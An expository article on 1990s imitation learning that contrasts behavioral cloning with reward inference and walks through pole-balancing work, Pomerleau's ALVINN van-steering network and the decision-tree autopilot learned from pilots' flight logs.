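# Copying actions versus inferring goals in 1990s imitation learning

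## Two ways to learn from watching someone act

Imitation learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone who can already do it, such as a driver or a person keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. Engineers were building such programs by the early 1960s. From then through most of the 1990s, the usual method was to have the program learn to copy what the person did in each situation. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed instead working out what the person was trying to achieve and letting the program find its own way to achieve it.

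Both methods can start from the same recording, and they may well produce the same driving under familiar conditions, but they differ when conditions change.

### One driver, one lane

One example is a driver keeping a car in its lane on a straight road. The driver is the *demonstrator*, the person or agent whose behavior a program records and learns from. The *state* is the set of numbers that describes the situation at one moment. This example needs only three: the car's distance $x$ to the right of the lane's center, its heading $\theta$ relative to the road, and its speed $v$. The *action* $a$ is what the driver does, represented here by the angle of the front wheels.

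The *dynamics* are the rule by which the present state and action produce the next state. For a car at a steady, moderate speed, with a time step $\Delta t$ and a distance $L$ between the front and rear axles, a rough version is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{v\,\Delta t}{L}\tan a_t .$$

The steering angle appears only in the second equation. Turning the wheels changes the heading, and the heading moves the car sideways a step later, so the driver has to act before the car is where it should be. Most of the tasks in this literature have a similar lag, which is a large part of why they take skill.

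A *trace* is the time-ordered record of states and actions from one demonstration, $(s_0,a_0),(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_T,a_T)$. A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action for each state. The driver presumably has something like a policy, but nobody can observe it directly. The trace samples it only at the states the driver passed through.

A *goal* is a target state or a set of target values: here $x=0$ and $\theta=0$. A *reward function* is a score for every state (or every state and action), and the agent is taken to maximize its long-run total. For the driver it might be

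$$R(s,a) = -x^2 - c\,a^2 .$$

This formula contains more information than the goal. It penalizes a car one meter off center four times as much at each moment as a car half a meter off, and the constant $c$ sets the trade-off between avoiding sharp steering and returning quickly to the center. Two drivers with the same goal can have different values of $c$, and a passenger would notice the difference in how they steer.

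### The two procedures

Copying goes like this:

1. Record one or more traces.
2. Pool the state-action pairs and treat each as a training example, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the right answer.
3. Fit a policy that reproduces the answers as closely as possible:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_\pi \sum_i \ell\big(\pi(s_i),\,a_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is some measure of how far the predicted action lies from the recorded one.

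4. Put $\hat\pi$ in control.

This is *behavioral cloning* (spelled "behavioural" in many of the sources), and the resulting controller is a *clone*. The formula does not include the dynamics or time, so shuffling the pairs would leave the result unchanged.

*Reward inference*, which has gone by the name of inverse reinforcement learning since 1998, takes more machinery:

1. Record the demonstrator's behavior.
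2. Get hold of the dynamics, either from an engineer's equations or by fitting them to data.
3. Search for a reward function $R$ under which the demonstrator did at least as well as any alternative would have done from the same start:

$$\sum_t R(s_t,a_t) \;\ge\; \sum_t R(s'_t,a'_t)$$

for every other sequence of actions $a'_t$ and the states $s'_t$ to which those actions would have led. (Usually more than one $R$ will pass, which turns out to matter a great deal.)

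4. Plan with $R$ and the dynamics, that is, compute the policy with the highest total reward, and put that policy in control.

Suppose someone moves the program into a car with half the distance between its axles. By the second equation of the dynamics, the same wheel angle now turns the car twice as fast. The clone still produces the old angles, which are too sharp for this car. A program with the inferred reward function and the new value of $L$ can plan again and find gentler angles, because what the driver cared about has not changed. But the second procedure requires someone to supply the dynamics, its search in step 3 is much harder than fitting a curve, and if the inferred reward function is wrong, the planner will produce effective plans for the wrong goal.

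### Why copying appealed

Around 1990, engineers had several ways to control a difficult machine, and copying someone's actions looked good largely because the other methods had problems.

The textbook approach was to derive a controller from a mathematical model of the process. Fu wrote in *Learning Control Systems*, a review of early work in the field, that when the designer has all the prior information about the process, standard optimization yields the best controller. Many industrial processes don't meet that condition. In *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, Sammut (1996) pointed to some that are too complicated to model accurately and others whose surroundings are too poorly understood. His example was the container crane, which carries a heavy load on a swinging rope between dock and ship. Sammut wrote that control theory had no optimal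 strategy for maximizing a crane's throughput, yet some human operators did far better than both their colleagues and the automatic systems.

An engineer without a model could sometimes write rules by hand that worked. In 1991 Sammut and Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, published a strategy for holding a satellite steady that amounted to a lookup table for each axis of rotation. The table for yaw (rotation to the left or right) had three bands for the angle and five for its rate of change, which made fifteen boxes, each containing an instruction to the thrusters. The thrusters stayed off if both angle and rate were acceptable, and fired at full power if the angle was negative and the rate very negative. The edges of the boxes came from the spacecraft designers' specifications of which regions were optimal, acceptable and unacceptable. Writing the rules by hand was feasible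 because the problem had few variables and the two of them could foresee the situations that would arise. Sammut conceded that for other problems the number of rules "may become impossibly large".

Sammut argued that asking an expert for the rules often fails because many control skills are "sub-cognitive", meaning that people perform them without thinking and have no conscious access to how they do it. The pilot of a large airliner, which responds slowly, can plan ahead and describe the plan, but a fighter pilot has to react too fast for conscious thought and so has nothing to describe. The good crane operators were in the same position as the fighter pilot. The engineer should therefore ask for a demonstration instead of an explanation. In the method that *Behavioural Cloning*, a summary by Sammut's group at the University of New South Wales, describes, a log pairs each action with the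 situation that gave rise to it, and a learning program turns the log into rules that reproduce the skill.

That left trial and error, in which a program tries actions and keeps the ones that work. In *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints*, Suc and Bratko (1999) complained that such programs typically started with no prior knowledge of the system, which led to slow experimentation, a low success rate and controllers that nobody could interpret. They observed that people rarely learn to operate a machine from scratch and instead watch someone experienced first. A failed trial is harmless on a simulated pole but expensive on a working crane or an aircraft, and a log of a competent operator's actions leaves out most of these failures.

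Readability mattered to this group. Sammut left neural networks out of his survey because their output was hard to interpret, and he hoped that explicit rules would help explain the skill and improve how people teach it. The UNSW summary included a possible use for airlines. Training a Boeing 747 pilot was very expensive, so a program that shortened the training or identified unsuitable candidates early would save money.

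Sammut thought that operators could not articulate their low-level skill but were usually aware of their goals and subgoals. He therefore proposed that engineers write the top level of a controller by hand, since it relied on knowledge people could state, and use machine learning to build the specialized controllers beneath it from recorded performance. Nobody would then need to infer a goal from behavior, because the operator could state it.

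This is reasonable for goals but less so for reward functions. In an earlier crane study whose data Suc and Bratko reused, six student volunteers learned to bring a simulated load to the same target position. Some worked fast but less reliably, while others went slowly to keep the rope from swinging. All six could have named the target, but it seems doubtful that any of them could have said how many extra seconds they would accept to avoid a given amount of swing.

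### Thirty years of balancing poles

The favorite test in early imitation learning was balancing a pole hinged to a cart that moves along a track. In the usual version, the state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the action is a push to the left or right. The pole falls over if left alone, so each push soon affects whether it stays up, and it is easy to see whether the controller works.

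By Suc and Bratko's account the first person to practice what later became behavioral cloning was probably P. E. K. Donaldson of the Physiological Laboratory in Cambridge. He presented a fitting technique called error decorrelation at a medical electronics conference in 1960. Donaldson (1964), in *Error Decorrelation Studies on a Human Operator Performing a Balancing Task*, then applied it to a person whose actions fed back into what that person saw next, in a setting where the experimenter could not inject test disturbances. He found that a time delay plus a "three-term controller" represented the operator fairly well. In modern notation that is

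$$u(t) = K_P\,e(t-\tau) + K_I\int_0^{t-\tau} e(r)\,dr + K_D\,\dot e(t-\tau),$$

where $u$ is the operator's output, $e$ is the error that the operator is trying to remove and $\tau$ is the reaction delay. The output depends on how large the error is, how much of it has accumulated, and how fast it is changing. Fitting the operator means finding three gains and a delay. The fitted model also predicted the operator's characteristic frequency, which is better evidence than a close fit alone. Donaldson was a physiologist's engineer and his subject was the human being; a machine that could take over the balancing was something of a by-product.

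For Bernard Widrow at Stanford the machine was the point. His building block was the Adaline, an "adaptive linear" unit that multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the products to a threshold term $w_0$, and outputs only the sign of the sum:

$$y = \operatorname{sign}\Big(w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i\Big).$$

For a cart and pole, $+1$ can mean a push to the right and $-1$ a push to the left. During training, a teacher supplies the correct push, and after each example the weights are adjusted slightly to move the sum toward the teacher's answer. In *Pattern Recognition and Adaptive Control* (1962), Widrow explained that once a system's state is represented as a pattern, learning to control the system is the same problem as learning to classify patterns, so any method that can sort pictures or letters into categories can also serve as a controller. All later cloning depends on this idea.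 Widrow and F. W. Smith developed it in a 1964 paper on "pattern-recognizing control systems". The approach became common enough that Fu treated trainable controllers built from linear classifiers as one of four main families of learning control.

Widrow returned to the problem in the late 1980s, when neural networks were back in fashion. Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* lists a 1987 paper, "The Original Adaptive Neural Net Broom-Balancer", and a 1988 paper with V. V. Tolat on a balancer with visual inputs. Course slides from Harvey Mudd College describe Tolat and Widrow's experiment. The input was a pair of 5-by-11-pixel images of the pole, taken a tenth of a second apart. One image shows the pole's angle, but it takes two to show which way the pole is moving. The network was a single Adaline with a threshold and 110 weights, one for each pixel. It trained on 4,225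 image pairs, each labeled with the force a teacher indicated, though only the direction of the force was used. After 1,000 training cycles the error was 3.4 percent, and the trained unit could balance the pole. The method used no equation of motion. Others were doing similar work. A bibliography of broom balancing that Plonski, an engineer at the Aerospace Corporation, posted to the Usenet discussion network includes a 1988 paper by Guez and Selinsky, "A Neuromorphic Controller with a Human Teacher".

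Michie had meanwhile come to imitation through work on trial-and-error learning. In 1968 he and R. A. Chambers published BOXES, a program that divided the states of the cart and pole into regions and learned one action for each by trial and error. Chambers and Michie (1969), in *Man-Machine Co-operation on a Learning Task*, added a person to the learning process. They said they were interested in how machines could build strategies as well as produce results, and they expected this to happen in interactive systems where person and machine each contribute what is hard for the other. Suc and Bratko credit this work as the first to capture a real-time control skill in rules.

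In 1990, Michie, Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie published "Cognitive Models from Subcognitive Skills", a book chapter on industrial control. Sammut calls it the first demonstration of behavioral cloning, with pole balancing as the task. As he defines the method, the experimenter records a skilled operator's actions and the situations in which they occurred, and an induction program (one that generalizes from examples) turns the record into situation-action rules. He claims that, with enough recorded examples, such rules behave much as the operator did. This claim of resemblance is weaker than a claim about how long the pole stays up, and it leaves open how well the rules would work with a different pole or cart.

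Sammut's "first" and Suc and Bratko's "probably Donaldson" are hard to reconcile, and the disagreement is mostly about what should count. Donaldson fitted the coefficients of an equation whose form he had chosen in advance. Widrow's weights were a policy, but a person could not read them, and Sammut's survey covers only readable rules. The 1969 work is the hardest case because it was rule-based and Michie was an author. The 1990 chapter was plausibly the first to run the whole sequence, from an operator's log through a general-purpose induction program to readable rules. Fitting a policy to someone else's recorded actions was by then about thirty years old.

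The term "behavioural cloning" is newer than the method. Suc and Bratko trace the term to a 1993 publication by Michie, who had used the method a year earlier with Sammut and two colleagues to build an autopilot from pilots' logs. By 1996 Sammut was using it as a section heading and applying it to the earlier pole-balancing work. Widrow's line of work developed without the term. It came from neural-network research, as did ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van and was the best-known copying system of the period.

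## How ALVINN learned to steer by copying a driver

Dean Pomerleau developed ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It steered the Navlab, a Chevy van carrying cameras, a laser range finder and several computers. Tolat and Widrow's broom balancer had already mapped a coarse image directly to a push left or right. ALVINN did much the same for driving, with a larger image and a finer set of actions.

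ALVINN learned from a person's driving, and it drove well. But most of its training examples had steering labels that did not come from a driver, so its success is weaker evidence that copying works than it seems.

### From picture to steering command

The version that Pomerleau described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) has three layers of units. The first is a 30-by-32 grid of brightness values, 960 numbers in all, which a program computes from the camera image. Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, his doctoral thesis, explained the reduction. Each of the 960 values stands for a 16-by-16 patch of the original image, and the program averages a random 3 percent or so of the pixels in that patch. With a color camera, the value of a pixel is

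$$p = \frac{B}{255} + \frac{B}{R+G+B},$$

where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are its red, green and blue components. The first term measures brightness and the second measures blueness. A shadow lowers the first term but raises the second, because the light that reaches a shaded spot comes mostly from the blue sky, so shadows nearly vanish from the sum. Pavement stays bright, since it has more blue in it than grass or dirt.

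Every input connects to each of five hidden units, and every hidden unit connects to each of 30 output units, which makes $960\times5+5\times30=4{,}950$ weights. A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs as Widrow's Adaline did, but passes the sum through a smooth S-shaped curve instead of outputting only its sign. Because the curve is smooth, back-propagation can train both layers of weights together. It computes how much each weight contributed to the error at the outputs and adjusts that weight slightly to reduce it. Pomerleau tried up to 70 hidden units and settled on four in the thesis, because larger networks took longer to train and did not drive significantly better.

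The 30 output units stand for steering directions, from a sharp left through straight ahead to a sharp right. To get a command, the program finds the most active unit and takes the center of mass of the "hill" of activation around it:

$$\hat u = \frac{\sum_i i\,x_i}{\sum_i x_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and the sum runs over the units in the hill. The answer can fall between two units, so the van is not limited to 30 steering angles.

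In training, the network has to learn to produce such hills. If the correct direction lies at some point along the row of outputs, and $d_i$ is the distance of unit $i$ from that point, the target activation is

$$x_i = e^{-d_i^2/10}.$$

Pomerleau found the constant 10 by experiment. It gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sqrt5$, or a little over two units. When the correct direction falls exactly halfway between two units, the nearest unit on each side is half a unit away, the next is one and a half away, and so on:

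| Distance from the correct direction | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target activation | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Pomerleau printed 0.04 for the sixth value, but the formula gives 0.049. The two middle units get the same target, so the center of mass lies midway between them, as it should.

Two simpler ways to encode a direction have drawbacks. The first is to switch on only the unit nearest to the correct direction. A road that shifts by a few pixels can then require one unit to go from fully on to fully off, and a network has trouble learning to respond so differently to two nearly identical pictures. The second is to use one output whose level runs from full left to full right. If some features of the image indicate a hard left and others a hard right, the output averages them and the van goes straight ahead.

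Pomerleau compared the three encodings on 66 images from a stretch of road that the networks had not trained on. Steering error was 34 percent higher for the one-unit-on networks than for the networks with the hill, and 59 percent higher for the single-output networks.

### The first ALVINN had no driver to copy

*ALVINN*, a paper Pomerleau presented in 1988, describes an earlier and larger network trained without any human driving. A program drew 1,200 road scenes, varying the width and curvature of the road, the lighting, the position of the van and much else. Because the program had drawn the road, it could calculate the arc that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead, and it labeled each picture with that arc. This was supervised learning of a policy, but the actions came from a geometric rule rather than a demonstrator.

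After 40 passes through the pictures, the network drove the Navlab along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. Carnegie Mellon's conventional image-processing system was doing the same course at twice that speed. With later improvements, the synthetic scheme took the van along the path at up to 1.8 meters per second in sun, rain and snow. (Pomerleau gave this as 3.5 miles per hour, though it works out to 4.)

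The 1991 article listed the scheme's problems. Drawing the pictures took about six hours on a workstation, and training took 45 minutes on a supercomputer on board the van. Networks trained on gently curving roads failed when the real road bent sharply. A program that could draw convincing multi-lane or off-road scenes would have been prohibitively complex.

One advantage of the synthetic scenes was that the drawing program could put the van anywhere relative to the road's center, so the network trained on many off-center views, each paired with the steering that would correct it.

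### Five minutes with a driver

Training "on the fly" replaced the earlier method. A person drove the Navlab at about 4 miles per hour while the network trained on the current camera image, with the person's current steering direction as the correct output. Training took about five minutes.

Pomerleau named two problems with doing this naively. A good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the camera never records the road from half a meter to the left, and the network never learns how to steer back from there. When the network drives by itself, it will sometimes stray and face an image unlike any it trained on, so it is likely to stray further. The training data lack *recovery examples*, which show the right action in a state that the van reaches only after a mistake. Pomerleau had foreseen this in 1988, when training on a live driver was still only a plan, and wrote that the network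 "must not solely be shown examples of accurate driving".

The other problem is the order of the data. A driver on a long straight road supplies hundreds of nearly identical images, all labeled "straight ahead". Each one adjusts the weights a little, and after enough of them the network loses what it had learned about curves.

Pomerleau traced both problems to training data that did not represent the whole task, but they need different fixes. The network received images of curves during training, so a program can keep it from forgetting how to steer through them by storing some of those images and showing them again. This doesn't teach the network to recover from steering errors, because nobody recorded any recoveries to store.

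According to his thesis, Pomerleau considered and rejected the obvious way to record corrections, which was to have the driver swerve on purpose and steer back. Someone would have had to switch learning off each time the driver steered away from the center and on again for the return, or the network would have learned to swerve off the road too. The driver would also have had to swerve in many different settings, which would have been slow, and dangerous in traffic. Of the options he listed, only deliberate swerving would have kept ALVINN a pure copying system, because a person would have made the corrections.

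### Shifting the picture

Instead of moving the van, Pomerleau used a program to make 14 more images from each camera image, showing the road as the camera would have seen it from different positions. In the 1991 article, seven were shifted to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 meters, up to 1.75 meters from the driver's line. Other versions chose the shifts at random and also rotated the view by up to 6 degrees. The maximum random shift was 1.25 meters in one of these versions and 0.6 meters in his thesis.

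To fill in a pixel of a shifted image, the program calculates which spot on the ground that pixel would show, assuming the ground is flat, and looks up the same spot in the original image. Things close to the van move far across the image and distant things hardly move, as they should. The program can compute the mapping in advance, so making a shifted image takes no longer than shrinking the original.

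Some pixels in a shifted image show ground outside the camera's original view. At first, the program filled each of these from the nearest visible spot, which smeared the painted lane markings sideways at the edge of the picture. Larger shifts produced longer smears and had sharper steering corrections in their labels, so the network learned to steer by the length of the smear. Real camera images have no smears, and the network drove badly on them. Pomerleau then had the program extend features parallel to the direction of travel, as real lane markings run. The average error on 100 test images fell from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

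The shifted image also needs a new label, because the driver's steering was right for the van's actual position. In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau calculated this label with a steering rule called pure pursuit, in which the vehicle follows an arc to a point some distance ahead.

1. Suppose the driver is steering along an arc of radius $r_p$, and let $l$ be the lookahead distance. By the time the van is $l$ further along, it will have moved sideways from its original straight-ahead line by

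$$d_p = r_p - \sqrt{r_p^2 - l^2}.$$

This gives a target point $T$, which lies $l$ ahead of the van and $d_p$ to the side.

2. Now imagine that the van is a distance $\delta$ further away from $T$ to the side, and that its heading is turned away from $T$ by an angle $\theta$. If it drove straight ahead for a distance $l$, it would miss $T$ by

$$d = \cos\theta\,\big(d_p + \delta + l\tan\theta\big).$$

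3. The arc that leads to $T$ instead has the radius

$$r = \frac{l^2+d^2}{2d}.$$

The last formula follows from Pythagoras's theorem. An arc of radius $r$ that starts straight ahead and passes through a point $l$ ahead and $d$ to the side must satisfy $(r-d)^2+l^2=r^2$, and solving for $r$ gives the formula. The program then centers the target hill of activation on the output that corresponds to $r$.

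Take a driver who is going straight, so that $d_p=0$, and a view shifted by half a meter with no rotation. Pomerleau set $l$ to the distance that the van covers in two to three seconds. At 5 miles per hour and 2.5 seconds, $l$ is about 5.6 meters and $r$ comes out at roughly 31 meters, close to the sharpest turn that the outputs in the thesis could usually represent. At 55 miles per hour, $l$ is about 61 meters and the same half-meter error calls for an arc with a radius of 3.8 kilometers, which is barely a turn at all. (If a random shift and rotation called for a turn sharper than the outputs could represent, the program threw that combination away and drew another.)

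### What the driver contributed

The calculation uses only one number from the driver, $r_p$. The program set the sizes of the shift and the rotation, while Pomerleau chose the lookahead distance and assumed that a displaced van should head for $T$. He stated this assumption in a footnote in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, where he described the "correct" direction (the quotation marks are his) as the one that cancels the added displacement and brings the van to the point the person was steering toward. This method labeled fourteen of every fifteen new training examples.

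ALVINN's recoveries therefore came from a geometric model of the van and an assumption about what the driver was trying to do, rather than from copying anyone. The thesis describes $T$ as a point "assumed to be in the center of the road", which makes the scheme look much like the one from 1988. In both, a rule computes the arc that returns the van to the center of the road a fixed distance ahead. The 1988 scheme got the center from the drawing program, while the later one got it from the driver's steering.

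The designer supplied the goal (be at $T$) rather than inferring it from the driver's behavior, and also supplied a small planner that reaches it. The network learned to imitate the planner from pictures. The scheme has no reward function, only a target point and one fixed way of getting back to it. An unhurried driver might return to the center more slowly than an impatient one, but both would get identical recovery labels if they were driving straight at the same speed when the camera took the picture.

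Pomerleau offered some evidence that the model only fills in what the driver would have done anyway. He cited a study by Reid, Solowka and Billing in which people driving at 50 kilometers per hour responded to a one-meter displacement by steering along arcs with radii between 511 and 1,194 meters. He wrote that pure pursuit with a lookahead of 2.3 seconds gives a radius of 594 meters. His own formula gives about 511, at the sharp end of the human range but arguably still in it. The labels were therefore plausible human steering. But he had chosen the lookahead rule because it gave accurate and stable control of the van, and he did not report fitting it to the driver. If that driver would have corrected more gently, the training data would not have shown it.

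The method was still safe and took few resources, and it supplied what the driver could not. But ALVINN's good driving doesn't show that copying a careful driver is enough, because its designer had concluded that it wasn't and added what was missing.

### The buffer

For the forgetting problem, Pomerleau kept a buffer of 200 training examples. In the version from the 1991 article, each training cycle goes like this:

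1. Take one camera image and reduce it to 30 by 32.
2. Make the 14 shifted copies and compute their labels, which gives 15 new examples.
3. Discard 15 old examples from the buffer: the 10 on which the network currently makes the smallest error, and 5 chosen at random.
4. Put in the new ones, run back-propagation once over all 200, and start again.

Discarding the examples that the network already handles well keeps a long straight stretch of road from filling the buffer. The five random removals deal with the driver's mistakes. If the driver's attention lapses and the van briefly points the wrong way, the network will keep making a large error on that example, so a rule that discarded only examples with small errors would keep it almost indefinitely. Pomerleau also considered discarding the examples with the largest errors, but a large error may equally mean that the example is correct and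 new.

By the time of the thesis he preferred a different rule, which discards the example whose removal brings the average steering direction in the buffer closest to straight ahead. This builds in the knowledge that left and right turns balance out over a long enough drive, which the network would otherwise have had to learn from a few minutes of driving.

In 1991, ALVINN's network learned to drive in about 50 training cycles. Each cycle takes in one camera image, so the network learned from roughly 50 real pictures and 700 altered ones.

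### A test of the two remedies

To measure the effect of the shifted images and the buffer, Pomerleau trained three networks on the same 150 meters of bicycle path, which ended in a long right turn. Each then drove a different 100-meter section at 4 miles per hour. The network trained only on the raw images and the driver's steering soon went off the right side of the path. The network trained with shifted images but no buffer stayed on the path but averaged 28.9 centimeters right of center, with a standard deviation of 62.7 centimeters. The network trained with both had an average offset of 2.7 centimeters and a standard deviation of 14.8 centimeters.

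This is good evidence that the full method works, but weaker evidence about the effect of missing recoveries. Pomerleau blamed the first network's failure on the right turn at the end of its training, which is the forgetting problem. The shifted images add recoveries, but they also add variety, which helps prevent forgetting. Pomerleau stated the missing-recovery problem very clearly, but he didn't report results for a network with the buffer and no shifts, so the experiment doesn't show how large that problem was.

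In a separate test on the same section of the path, with fewer fallen leaves, he compared the fully trained network with a human driver. Over three runs at 5 miles per hour, the network averaged 1.6 centimeters right of center, with a standard deviation of 7.2 centimeters. The human driver was steadier, with a standard deviation of 5.5 centimeters, but averaged 4.0 centimeters off center, perhaps because they misjudged where the middle of the van was.

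### Roads, speeds and distances

The bicycle path was a demanding place to learn because it had five sharp curves and averaged 2.9 meters wide, which left the 2.55-meter-wide van less than 20 centimeters on either side. A network could learn the path in about three minutes and then drive it in the opposite direction at up to 10 miles per hour, so it had not just memorized the sequence of turns. It could also drive in weather it had not trained in, except for snow. In the processed image, bare pavement is usually brighter than its surroundings but darker than snow, and a network trained on one arrangement could not drive on the other.

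By 1991 Pomerleau had also trained networks for a dirt access road, a suburban street and a two-lane highway with painted lines. The networks drove the van for up to half a mile, until the road ended or they came to a difficult intersection. Their top speed was 20 miles per hour, the limit of the Navlab's hydraulic drive and more than twice as fast as any other sensor-based system had driven that van. In Germany, Ernst Dickmanns had a car driving at 60 miles per hour on the autobahn, using hand-written software that tracked features such as lane markings. Pomerleau acknowledged that Dickmanns's system was faster but argued that ALVINN was more flexible, because it could learn a new kind of road from a few minutes of driving, without a new program.

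Other networks, which used a laser sensor instead of a camera, followed roads in total darkness, avoided obstacles and drove alongside railroad tracks. Each network handled only one kind of situation, so Pomerleau needed additional mechanisms to choose among them. The networks also had no information about the destination, so he added a map module to decide which way to turn at intersections and when to stop.

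On a faster vehicle, ALVINN reached 55 miles per hour. In its best-known run, a network trained on two miles of road drove 21.2 miles on a four-lane divided highway without human intervention. The thesis calls this a world distance record for autonomous navigation. *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* gives a similar upper limit of 22 miles.

### Passing cars, guardrails and a ditch

A network like this uses whatever in the image correlates with the driver's steering, whether or not the driver was looking at it. Pomerleau once trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the return trip, when the ditch was on the left. He examined the hidden units and found that they responded only weakly to the road and strongly to the ditch.

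The same fault appeared in subtler forms on highways. The training stretch had grass to the left of the road, which appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the image. The triangle grew as the van moved left, so the network relied on its size as a guide to steering. When a guardrail replaced the grass, that part of the image became bright. On the 32 test images with a guardrail, the average steering error was more than double the average for all 180, enough to take the van off the road.

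Passing cars were a problem for the same reason. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, noted that a typical four-minute training run includes few or none. In highway tests, a network without special preparation often swerved toward or away from a passing car, depending on whether the car was brighter or darker than the background. These swerves were small enough that the safety driver did not intervene. The network drove for about four miles, on a stretch with little traffic and no guardrails, before it reached a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge. There it swerved so hard that the safety driver had to take over.

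The thesis argues that a longer training drive would not solve this problem. Training minimizes the total error over all the examples. If the grass is a good guide on thousands of images and a bad one on the few that show a bridge, a network that relies on the grass still has the lower total error. Giving extra weight to the images with large errors would help with the bridges, but it would also teach the network to copy the driver's mistakes.

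Pomerleau again manufactured the missing data. Three out of every four times an image was presented, a program added a patch of uniform brightness or changed the brightness of an existing region, mostly toward the upper corners, and kept the correct steering the same. In effect, he was training the network to ignore things at the side of the road, which the driver knew didn't matter but could not convey by steering. Adding ordinary random noise to every pixel made the driving worse, because it blurred the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass intact.

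The network that drove 21.2 miles had trained with these patches. It crossed the bridge that had stopped the earlier network, and its run ended where the road changed width.

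## How pilots' flight logs were turned into an autopilot

ALVINN's driving skill was stored as several thousand numbers, and Pomerleau had to study the hidden units to discover that one network was steering by a ditch. Claude Sammut and Donald Michie wanted copies of human skills that a person could read, and they wanted to try the method on a harder task than balancing a pole. In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues recorded people flying a simulated aircraft, fed the recordings to a program that builds decision trees, and used the trees to control the simulator.

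The trees flew the whole course and landed, but the experimenters had divided the flight into stages beforehand and written the code that moved from one stage to the next. The rules were also brittle, partly because the logs were incomplete.

### Ninety flights over one course

Shiraz and Sammut, who later used a similar setup, identify the simulated aircraft as a Cessna 150, a small trainer, in *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples Using Ripple-down Rules and Machine learning*. The pilot used a mouse in place of the stick. Moving it forward or back controlled the elevator, which pitches the nose, and moving it sideways controlled the "rollers" (the ailerons), which tilt the wings. Keystrokes changed the thrust and flaps in fixed steps, and nobody used the rudder.

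Three people flew the same plan 30 times each. It had seven stages:

| Stage | What the pilot had to do | Where the stage ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take off and climb | At an altitude of 2,000 feet |
| 2 | Level out and fly straight ahead | 32,000 feet from the start |
| 3 | Turn right to a heading of about 330° and hold it | At a north-south distance of 42,000 feet |
| 4 | Turn left, back toward the runway | At a heading between 140° and 180° |
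| 5 | Line up with the runway | Within 5° of its heading, with the wings within 10° of level |
| 6 | Descend, keeping in line | At the runway |
| 7 | Land | On the ground |

The simulator evidently counted headings counterclockwise, because the aircraft started facing north and a right turn led to 330°. On an ordinary compass, the same turn would lead to 30°.

Whenever the pilot changed a control, the simulator wrote a record to a file. One flight could produce up to 1,000 records, and the 90 flights together produced about 90,000. Each record held the control settings and 15 facts about the aircraft, including its altitude, airspeed and rate of climb, its distance from the runway in two directions, its heading, the angles of the nose and wings, how fast those angles were changing, and the remaining fuel.

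The log did not record what the pilots saw through the windshield. The experimenters had told them to head for a particular point in the scenery in the third stage, and the cue for the fourth was the last grid line drawn on the ground. The learning program received a heading and a distance instead. These were good substitutes on this course, but the program was predicting the pilots' actions from information slightly different from what they had used. Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, dealt with this in later experiments by displaying no landscape, so the pilot had only the instruments.

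### Preparing the log

In the simplest form of behavioral cloning, each example pairs an action with the state at the same moment. A pilot acts in response to something that happened earlier, so the pairs are slightly wrong. Sammut explained in his 1996 review that people take at least a second to respond to a sudden event in flight, and that it is impossible to know which event they responded to. A pilot often anticipates where the aircraft will be and has the response ready before the event occurs.

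The team settled for a fixed lag. The simulator kept its recent states in a buffer, and when the pilot acted, it recorded the action along with the state from a time $\tau$ earlier. (Shiraz and Sammut, who followed the 1992 experiment on this point, set the lag at one second.) The clone therefore learned a policy of the form

$$a_t = \hat\pi(s_{t-\tau}),$$

and it had to fly with the same lag. When a tree produced a control setting, the autopilot put the setting in a queue and applied it $\tau$ later. An autopilot that applied it immediately would have started every maneuver too early. At 100 knots an aircraft covers about 170 feet each second, so the error would have been considerable.

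The recorded stick movements had to be filtered. The effects of the elevator and rollers are cumulative, so if the pilot pushes the stick to the left, the aircraft keeps rolling until the stick is back in the center. To bank, a pilot pushes the stick over briefly and then centers it. Because the simulator recorded every change, a single push to position 4 and back could be logged as 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. Most of these values are only points the stick passed through, and the small ones would have dominated the data. A filter program kept only the values at which the stick stopped or turned back, which are 4 and 0 in this example. If $u(t)$ is the position of the control, these are the points where $du/dt$ passes through zero.

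The tree-building program, Ross Quinlan's C4.5, predicts categories, not numbers. Another program therefore divided each control's range into bands, based on how often the pilot had used each setting, and gave each band a label such as "pitch up 5" for a strong pull on the stick or "pitch up 1" for a gentle one. Sammut noted that badly chosen bands make the control too fine or too coarse, and that C4.5 ignores the order of the labels. It treats predicting "pitch up 4" instead of "pitch up 5" as just as bad a mistake as pushing the nose down. ALVINN's training targets did reflect the order of its steering directions, because Pomerleau's hill of activation gave neighboring directions similar targets.

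The experimenters also kept the three pilots' data separate and built an autopilot for each, because people hold altitude in different ways. The preferred way is to adjust the throttle, since faster air over the wings produces more lift and lets an aircraft climb with its nose level. Other pilots leave the throttle alone and keep raising and lowering the nose. Either method works, but a mixture may not. C4.5 builds the tree for each control separately, so with pooled data the thrust tree might learn from the pilots who use the throttle while the elevator tree learns from those who use the nose. The autopilot would then correct the same error twice. Or each tree might learn from the pilots who left its control alone, and the autopilot would not correct the error at all.

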